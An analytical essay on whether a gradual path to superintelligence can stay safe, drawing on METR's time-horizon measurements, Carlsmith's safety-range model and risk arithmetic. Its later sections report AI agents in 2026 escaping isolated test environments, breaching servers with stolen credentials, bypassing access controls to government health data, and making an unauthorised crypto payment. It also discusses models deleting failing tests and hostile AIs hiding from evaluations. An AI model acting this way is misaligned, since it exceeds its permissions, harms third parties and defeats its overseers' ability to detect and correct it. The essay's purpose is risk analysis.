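# Social, Institutional and Technical Obstacles to a Safe Transition from Today's AI to Superintelligence

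## What the gradual path is and why it depends on more than technology

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from physics to military planning. As of December 2026, nobody has announced such a system. Many developers and researchers expect it to arrive through a long series of intermediate systems, each only somewhat more capable than the last. On this gradual path, they hope to make each system safe before they build the next. Whether the path stays safe depends partly on engineering, but also on whether people outside the laboratories learn of dangers in time and have the power to act.

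Researchers call an AI system aligned when its aims and conduct match what its developers or users legitimately intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to report success is misaligned in a minor and familiar way. The larger worry is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. The main protection against this is oversight, the whole process by which people observe AI systems and their developers, check what the developers report, judge it and act on it. An agency's oversight is incomplete if it cannot check the test results a company gives it, or if it can check them but cannot order a change.

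People can expect a step-by-step route to superintelligence and still be pessimistic about where it leads. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one possible route in which AIs build slightly smarter AIs, which build slightly smarter ones again, until the chain reaches superintelligence. There is no obvious reason for the chain to stop at the human level. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that adding computing power to an AI is far easier than enlarging a brain. Its best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player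 in three days. Go has fixed rules and an exact score, so the case is weak evidence about science or politics, where testing an idea takes time. But it does show that a step-by-step process can be fast, since AlphaGo Zero improved gradually by playing against itself.

### Three meanings of "gradual"

"Gradual" can mean that each system can do only slightly more than its predecessor, that months or years separate one step from the next, or that hospitals, armies, schools and firms take a long time to rely on what the laboratories have built. Only the first meaning, small steps, is part of the definition of the gradual path, so the whole path could still be completed within a year.

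AI can advance in small steps and still change quickly, with each new model spreading almost instantly. A developer might release two models a month, each able to complete tasks 10% longer than the last, and deliver each one to a billion users overnight through an automatic update. No single release would make much news, but after a year of these increases the newest model would handle tasks nearly ten times as long. Users would have changed systems 24 times, with about two weeks to discover what was wrong with each.

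Each property protects something different. Small steps mainly help engineers, since much of what they learned from testing one model probably holds for the next (whether society learns as well is disputed). A slow pace helps people whose work takes a minimum amount of time, such as a legislature that needs a year to pass a law or a research team that wants to follow users for six months. Slow spread limits the damage from a fault that nobody has found yet. Anyone who argues that AI will be safe because progress is gradual should therefore say which kind of gradualness they expect and who benefits from it.

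Adoption of AI currently seems to lag behind its capability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI systems keep reaching the top of new benchmark tests while their economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They attribute part of the gap to the benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to grade and which developers sometimes train for directly. When they tried AI on regular tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI, the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The delay in adoption might last if firms are holding back out of caution, but it will shrink as the models improve if firms are holding back because the models cannot yet do the work.

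### Why the problem is sociotechnical

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine how it behaves in use. The idea grew out of studies of British coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, published a study of mines that had switched to the mechanised "longwall" method. Before the change, small groups of men who had chosen one another did the whole job on a stretch of coal. The new method divided the job among several dozen men on three shifts, each man with a single task. When one shift did its part badly, the next had to deal with the problems, and the men no longer had the close groups that used to handle them. Trist and Bamforth found strain, absence and low output despite the better equipment. Trist and his colleagues later concluded that managers cannot design the machinery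 first and fit the people to it afterwards.

Researchers who study fairness in algorithms had already borrowed the term. In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting head of the White House science office, applied it to AI safety. They objected to treating safety as a technical problem that technologists could solve alone. An AI system that does exactly what its operator wants can still harm other people, and they argued that no small group of experts should decide by itself which harms count.

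A system can also fail when every component meets its specification. Suppose a bracket in an aircraft's wing is made exactly as designed, and is safe as long as mechanics check it for cracks after a certain number of takeoffs. The airline schedules inspections by flying hours instead, which gives similar intervals on long routes. Then the airline moves the aircraft to short routes, and takeoffs per flying hour triple. The mechanics follow the schedule and the regulator confirms that they did, but a crack grows between two inspections until the bracket breaks. No factory test of the bracket could have revealed the problem, because it lay in the combination of part, schedule and route. An AI model can fail in a similar way if its developer tests it in one setting, a customer connects it to email and payments in another, and the safeguards rely on a human reviewer who has come to approve everything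 unread.

The early steps of the gradual path also change the institutions that must supervise the later ones. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues that the greatest danger comes in the period between AI that can do most human economic work and superintelligence. Displaced office workers could push politics towards drastic measures. Countries without access to the best systems might attack before their rivals pull further ahead. Legislators who struggled to understand social media would face something that changes much faster. On this view, a slow pace gives governments more time to act, but it also gives disruption more time to weaken them. Leicht expects this period to last years, and does not apply the argument to people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that the period nearly disappears.

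People who expect a fast path can reach a similar conclusion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that substitutes for human researchers could compress decades of progress into years or months. They think the outcome would then depend on more than alignment, contrary to a common view. A small group of people could use an aligned superintelligence to seize power. New weapons could arrive before any treaty covers them, and societies would have to decide what they owe to digital minds. They grant that future AI could help with some of these problems, but argue that some decisions will come too early to hand over to it.

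Working institutions matter at least as much on the most pessimistic technical view as on the others. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, a prospect that may make problems such as the state of the labour market look secondary. But it proposes an aggressive policy response to stop anyone from building it, and only governments that have good information and can still act on it could deliver that.

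### Where the path stands in December 2026

A widely shared measure of progress along the path is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. If t is the time a task takes a person, h the model's horizon, and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

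P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so the horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model can run unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies a good deal between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

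In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Before the update, METR's chart had shown the horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the horizon would grow eightfold in a year, a little less than the tenfold growth in the example of the imaginary developer above.

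The trend deserves more confidence than any single figure. METR needed the new tasks because too few of the old ones were hard enough for current models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could bias the doubling time too.

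Steps that look the same size on this scale may also differ a lot in how much a model must improve to make them, and perhaps in how much work people must do to make it safe. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

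Progress looks less dramatic on tasks without checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a 24-hour horizon can replace an employee for three days, but it does not show that progress has stalled. Epoch finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics,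 where a computer can verify the answer and developers can train on the result.

Programming is a large part of building AI, so the technology is now speeding up its own development. The best outside estimate so far, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

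A small experiment points the same way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a model-training script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task, and it did not measure the speed-up over working without AI.

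*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Only months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who expected it soonest, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Because the new forecast relies on METR's imprecise estimate, the 2027 date is less certain than the shift toward earlier dates. The forecast also depends on the nontechnical assumption that nobody deliberately slows down AI development.

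Whether anyone could slow down, and would know when to, depends on institutions as much as on models. Can developers tell whether the next step is safe, and can the people who rely on their word check it? If the evidence points to danger, will anyone believe it when fakes are easy to make and trust is low, and will people still be able to change course?

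## What would have to hold for each step to be safe

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, describes each AI developer by two points on a scale of AI capability. The developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed. Its safety range is the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely with current methods and safeguards. Capability here includes both what a system is able to do and what the developer lets it do, so a developer can advance its frontier without further training, for example by giving an existing model internet access.

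A developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its range, and on a path with several developers each of them has to meet this condition. If F_i(t) is the frontier of developer i at time t, and S_i(t) is its safety range, the whole path is safe only if

F_i(t) ≤ S_i(t) for every developer i and every time t.

The condition does not directly limit how fast a developer can advance. A developer can advance very fast if its safety range grows even faster, but even slow progress is dangerous for one already at the edge of that range. In practice, time matters a great deal because safety research takes time. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that this would remain true even if AI systems did most of the research.

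Safe deployment is also a matter of degree, Carlsmith notes, and the model works with whatever probability of failure one picks as the standard. If one engineer accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and another accepts only one in a million, they can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is within range, and no experiment can settle that disagreement.

### What moves the frontier and the range

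Carlsmith names three "security factors" that determine whether developers meet the condition. Safety progress is the ability to extend the range of AI capability that developers can build safely. It includes better control over an AI's motives and limits on the damage an AI with bad motives could do, through either its immediate surroundings or the defences of the wider world. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a system or a development step is. It uses tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts of what the next training run will produce, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Capability restraint is the ability to slow, redirect or stop development when safety requires it. It includes a single company's caution, limits on computing power, agreements between rivals, laws, and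 boycotts.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with slime on its walls that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Each is of limited use without the others. A company that cannot stop will go past the point of danger even if it can measure the risk, and a company willing to stop needs accurate measurements to stop at the right point.

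Carlsmith adds a catch-all factor, backdrop capacity, which is roughly how well a civilisation functions in general. It covers wealth, health and education, the quality of public discussion and forecasting, the trustworthiness of governments and courts, and the ability to settle conflicts. Its influence is indirect. For example, a court that reliably enforces contracts makes a pact between two AI companies more dependable, and a competent press makes it harder to hide a bad test result.

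AI could raise or lower this capacity. The condition above doesn't cover that effect, because it concerns only whether each system is safe in itself. A chatbot that never comes close to causing loss of control could still fill public debate with convincing fakes, which would make it harder to assess the next system's risks and to agree on a slowdown.

How much of all this a civilisation needs depends on how hard the technical problem turns out to be. Carlsmith calls the difficulty the "problem profile" and treats it as a fact of nature: it includes, for instance, which training methods produce AIs that scheme against their developers. The "competence profile" is the set of problem profiles on which a civilisation would avoid disaster. The overall chance of failure is then a weighted sum,

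P(failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(failure | profile),

over all the problem profiles that people might face. Better institutions cannot change the first term, but they can lower the second. Carlsmith's aim is to lower it where effort achieves most, which may mean giving up on a guarantee of safety in the very worst case.

### The argument as five premises

As an argument that the gradual path can lead safely to superintelligence, the model needs five premises:

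1. Developers can extend the safety range far enough to include superintelligence.
2. Somebody can locate the edge of the range before a developer crosses it.
3. A developer that reaches the edge stops there until the range has grown.
4. The first three premises hold for every developer that could build a dangerous system.
5. When any of this goes wrong, people can still notice the error and correct it before the damage becomes permanent.

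Extending the range is mainly a technical task, although companies and governments decide how much money and time it gets. Locating the edge is partly technical, because it requires tests and forecasts, and partly institutional, because the results must reach someone with the power to act on them. Whether a developer stops is an institutional question that depends on who inside the company can halt a project, what the law requires, and what the company would lose. Getting every developer to stop is even harder, because a careful company cannot impose its caution on a competitor or a foreign state. Correcting errors depends most on social conditions. Employees have to report faults, the public has to believe true reports and doubt false ones, and hospitals or banks have to be able to manage without a system while someone repairs it.

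The first premise is necessary for reaching superintelligence, but not for staying safe. If the safety range never extends to superintelligence but every developer stops at the edge of that range, nobody loses control, and people only go without some of the benefits. Carlsmith calls this outcome "costly non-failure" and counts it as acceptable. The fifth premise is necessary only because the others will not hold perfectly.

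The premises can also partly substitute for one another. A developer that knows only roughly where the range ends may still be safe if it stops well before that point. If alignment turns out to be easy, the range may be so wide that developers hardly need to measure or stop at all.

### How small risks add up

The following figures are an illustration and do not estimate any real risk. Suppose the path has ten steps, and at each step there is a 5% chance of a serious failure. If no one corrects any failures, the chance of passing all ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Now suppose that people catch and repair some share of the failures in time. With p for the chance of failure at a step, c for the share caught and repaired, and n for the number of steps, the chance of getting through without an uncorrected failure is

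P(safe) = (1 − p(1 − c))^n.

The table gives the result for one developer, and for four developers who each take ten steps of their own.

| Share of failures caught and repaired | One developer | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 13% |
| 50% | 78% | 36% |
| 90% | 95% | 82% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98% |

With four developers, a catch rate of 90% leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of disaster, even though the same rate looks comfortable for one. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about all developers.

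Halving the failure rate to 2.5% has the same effect as catching half the failures, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer institutions to engineering. But different people control the two numbers. Engineers largely determine how often a system fails, and they can build the tools to monitor it. How many failures get caught and repaired also depends on whether anyone is looking, whether those who find a fault report it, whether others believe them, and whether someone can order a repair, and engineers cannot ensure any of these.

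Nobody knows the real share, because it is a fraction of all failures, including those no one has found. A case from 2026 gives some idea of how hard they are to find. In July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from an environment meant to be highly isolated and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where AI developers share their work. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, so the case is weak evidence about how often ordinary products fail. The later reports are better evidence about detection. In September, Fortune's *OpenAI rogue AI agents reached 12 more websites* (2026) described new data on sites whose involvement OpenAI had not detailed. By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity",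 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

A company can catch a failure while everyone else who might need to respond remains unaware of it. Outside researchers publicly documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had reportedly made to a German coding wiki, in activity going back to mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known of the problem for weeks. The company said it had not disclosed the incident because it resembled others it had already shared, and that standards for such disclosures were overdue.

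Catalogues of incidents have the same gap. For METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an AI agent searched public documents and found 24 usable cases. Of these, 21 came from recent Anthropic system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models) and three came from an OpenAI blog post. That imbalance may reflect how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. A count of known incidents can therefore rise because AI is behaving worse or because people are getting better at finding incidents.

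### Failures that come together

The multiplication is exact if 5% is the chance that a step fails given that all earlier steps went well. If 5% is instead the chance of failure someone assigns to each step in advance, the chance of passing all ten depends on how the failures are related. It could be as high as 95%, if either every step fails or none does, or as low as 50%, if at most one step can fail.

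Carlsmith's problem profiles give a reason to expect some connection between steps. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy, with no failures, or hard, with a 10% chance of failure at each step. The average chance of failure per step is still 5%, but the chance of passing all ten steps without any repairs rises from 60% to 67%. Each safe step is also evidence that alignment is easy, and after nine of them the chance of failure at the tenth has fallen to about 2.8%. This is a reason for optimism on a path that has gone well so far. It is much weaker if the hard part begins only once AI exceeds human ability, since safe steps below that level would then be little evidence about the steps above it.

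Multiple safeguards offer less protection when they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, with disaster occurring only if all ten fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the safeguards always fail under the same conditions, in which case nine of them add no protection.

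To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, AIs that pretend to be aligned during training, and good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations. The cheap techniques shared nearly all their weaknesses. Training on feedback from other AIs and "weak-to-strong" training, in which a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model, were vulnerable to the same six conditions. Training on human feedback was vulnerable to all of those six except collusion between AIs. Some proposals have a different pattern of weaknesses, such as "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. It would probably be much less capable, so a company in a competitive market has good reason to avoid it.

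The comparison is based on reasoning about how each technique works, not on measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. But if they are right, the overlap between safeguards has partly economic causes, and public funding for techniques that companies will not pay for could reduce it.

Their comparison leaves out monitoring, safety testing and governance, the layers that catch failures after training, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose a company's own monitor and an outside auditor each catch 70% of failures. If their misses are independent, together they catch 91%, and the chance of passing all ten steps in the earlier illustration is about 96%. If the auditor relies on the company's data and misses whatever the company misses, together they still catch only 70%, and the chance falls to 86%. An auditor adds protection only to the extent that its sources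 and methods differ from the company's.

### How far to trust the multiplication

Some forecasters distrust estimates made by multiplying a list of probabilities. Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

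Yudkowsky finds three faults in this kind of reasoning. People don't adjust each stage's probability on the assumption that all earlier stages went well, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that one route really was far more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. His reply is partly right, because multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but the probabilities themselves are hard to choose well.

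The ten-step illustration is open to the same suspicion. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, TFD describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which someone lists many ways for a disaster to happen, slightly overestimates the chance of each, and concludes that disaster is nearly certain. For a path of ten steps the two errors are the same, because underestimating the chance of passing each step means overestimating the chance of failing it. If the true risk per step were 3% instead of 5%, the chance of passing all ten with no repairs would be 74% instead of 60%. At 1% it would be 90%, and at 10% only 35%. Since 5% is a middling guess, the 60% deserves no weight as a forecast.

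The number of steps is just as arbitrary. Dividing the same path into 20 steps with a 5% risk each lowers the result to 36%, but a step half the size presumably carries less risk. If each carried about 2.5%, the result would be almost the same as before. So the calculation shows that small risks accumulate and that catching failures offsets this, but not whether smaller steps are safer or more dangerous.

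How likely disaster looks also depends on whether the listed conditions are for safety or for disaster, because a long list tends to make the outcome that requires it look less likely. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a risk model disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough for disaster and conjunctive if several must occur together, and it gives Carlsmith's earlier model of power-seeking AI as an example of the conjunctive kind. The five premises can partly replace one another, so the failure of one does not by itself mean disaster, and multiplying their probabilities together will probably overstate the danger.

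### Many capabilities and many developers

A single scale of capability is a simplification. A new model might be 5% better than its predecessor at biology and persuasion but twice as good at hacking. That is a modest step on average, but it may be far outside the range that the developer's security can handle. Carlsmith answers that the framework extends to many dimensions, where the task is to avoid unsafe regions instead of an unsafe height. This preserves the definition but makes the boundary between safe and unsafe much harder to find. Ten capabilities with only three levels each give 59,049 combinations, and no developer could test them all.

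John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepted the single scale as reasonable for a toy model but had a minor doubt about the safety range. The most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from what it could deploy safely given how large organisations really behave. Wentworth mainly criticised the three security factors. Each developer has its own frontier and range, so it is unclear whose range safety progress should extend and whose frontier restraint should hold back. On risk evaluation, he asked who tracks the danger, how the information reaches decision-makers, and why they would act on it. Carlsmith replied that the essay had already raised the problem of several developers and listed other complexities in a footnote, and that specifying who evaluates the risk would have made the model too detailed. That is a fair defence of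 a simple model, but the details it omits are largely the institutional conditions on which the second and third premises depend. Wentworth's realistic version of the safety range is more useful here because it reflects what a company can manage with its existing staff, deadlines and habits. That range can shrink when the safety team resigns, even if scientific knowledge stays the same.

Carlsmith's footnote also sets aside how one developer's risks affect another's. The condition F_i(t) ≤ S_i(t) treats each developer's safety range as independent of other developers, but the Hugging Face breach began in one company's test and ended on another company's servers. An AI with that kind of access could, for example, alter data that a third company uses to train its monitoring system. S_i would then depend on other developers' frontiers, so a cautious company could leave its safety range without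 building anything new.

This influence can also help. Developers share safety research, and OpenAI argued after the breach that models skilled at hacking can find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that no single company working in secret can solve AI safety, and called for "broad access to AI for every defender". Broad access could widen many safety ranges at once. But if it means models that anyone can download and modify, the condition also has to hold for more developers.

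## Whether gradual progress lets society learn from failures

People who prefer a gradual path usually hope that developers and governments will learn from each system's failures how to make the next one safe. Commercial flying became safe in roughly this way, as investigators traced crashes to their causes and regulators changed the rules. For this to work with AI, early systems have to fail in small ways, and somebody has to notice. The failures also have to resemble the dangers of stronger systems, or people will fix the wrong things. And institutions have to respond before the next system arrives. The incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt each of these four conditions.

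### Slow spread and slow takeoff

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call their view "AI as normal technology", expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They reason that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to rely on it are separate stages, and that each can only happen so fast. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners had rebuilt them around the production line. Where mistakes could do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis that the company Epic sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Such a failure harms patients, but hospitals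 can find it and drop the product before the whole health system depends on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that regulators and customers punish careless firms. Cruise, a driverless-car company, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. For the risks that remain, they recommend resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, which requires measures such as incident reporting and good tools for defenders. They don't offer this as a route to superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually defined. Their optimism also depends on the view that risk arises mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed of progress inside laboratories matters much less.

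Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that the safest combination is an early start and a slow takeoff, meaning slow progress from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it. Defenders argue that a year during takeoff is more useful than a year before it, because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and legislators can react to something they have seen. They also think an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely. If developers waited ten years while factories kept making better chips, whoever resumed first could use all the accumulated computing power at once and skip many intermediate systems.

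Companies can choose when to start, but they have much less influence over how fast the technology improves afterwards. A pause that also covered chip factories would not build up a stock of computing power. OpenAI sells the systems that this argument supports building, so outsiders have good reason to check the argument's steps themselves.

### The first system that could take over

MIRI accepts that developers will see many small failures, but doubts that the lessons will apply to an AI that could take over. Developers can correct the mistakes of an AI that cannot take over, but they would get no such chance with the first one that can. By then, the AI may be smarter than its overseers and have options that no earlier system had. Yudkowsky compares this to raising a dragon in a city. Its keepers can learn a lot while it is small, but they cannot test how it will behave once it could burn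 the city down, whether it grows up in a day or a decade.

Yudkowsky illustrates this worry by supposing that 24 things change between the period when people survive failures and the period when they don't. Attentive developers see early signs of 12 of these changes and imagine another six. The other six surprise them, and one surprise may be enough to cause a failure that people don't survive.

He also argues that continuous causes can have discontinuous outcomes, and uses a nuclear reactor as an example. Each fission releases neutrons that may cause further fissions. If k is the average number that each one causes, a single fission leads to a total of

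1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team raised k to about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes or so. AI may have thresholds of this kind. An agent slightly too weak to disable the software that monitors it gets caught, and a slightly stronger one does not.

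Yet Fermi's team crossed the threshold safely. They counted neutrons as they added each layer of the pile, predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself, and had control rods ready to stop it. They could do this because they had a good theory of neutrons. Nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI could take over, so the example supports small steps only where developers know what to measure.

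Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, objects that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt with the claim that they can learn nothing useful before it. Christiano accepts the first claim but not the second. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety group Redwood Research, similarly argues that a method won't necessarily fail just because the situation is different. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thinks the frightening case is an AI that works against its developers, because it can behave well until it is strong enough to win.

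A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let h be the chance, before any testing, that an AI is secretly hostile, and q the chance that a hostile AI gets through one test without giving itself away. If harmless AIs always pass and the tests are independent, then after n clean tests

P(hostile) = h·qⁿ / (h·qⁿ + 1 − h).

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of being hostile, and ten tests find no sign of hostility. If a hostile AI would give itself away in half of such tests, these results reduce the chance that it is hostile to about 0.02%. If it would give itself away in only one test in 20, they reduce the chance to 13%. If it would never give itself away, the chance stays at 20% however many tests it passes. Gradual progress helps if AIs go through a stage where they are hostile but bad at hiding it, and people look hard enough during that stage to catch them.

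Shlegeris sees no particular reason why methods for preventing such hostility should suddenly fail once AI becomes capable of takeover. Yudkowsky answered that the methods were already failing, since models were deleting tests they could not pass, and that nobody had halted development to find better ones. Part of the dispute is therefore about how developers behave. Even if patient developers could learn enough from weaker systems, Yudkowsky does not think any such developers exist today.

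### Small failures, found late

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after bypassing the controls that had blocked it. On 26 June another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Its reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned", and OpenAI discovered the payment in September. Both models' written output included doubts about whether their actions were ethical, which anyone reading it could have seen. The automated grader that scored the hospital research did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the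 answers correct.

The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of the 92 days it took to reach the prime minister's office, and then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Services Australia. ABC News'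 *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken too long.

If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, the length of task that the newest models can handle grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, in the three months it takes news of one failure to reach the government.

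Anthropic's record is similar. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got around a fee or an access token to reach data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. The company notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had used one form to send the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the case "unacceptable",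 according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Searching for failures afterwards is also unreliable. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own failures, as the optimistic argument predicts, but the oldest had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

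An outside tester was faster in one case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found during its own tests that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. It published its findings on 4 August and, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

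Most of these cases did little harm, which supports the first premise. Anthropic judged that the effects in its October cases were minimal, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records. But the harm was small largely because the tasks were harmless. An agent that can break into a government server to look up spending statistics could use the same method for something much worse.

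### Do these failures resemble later dangers?

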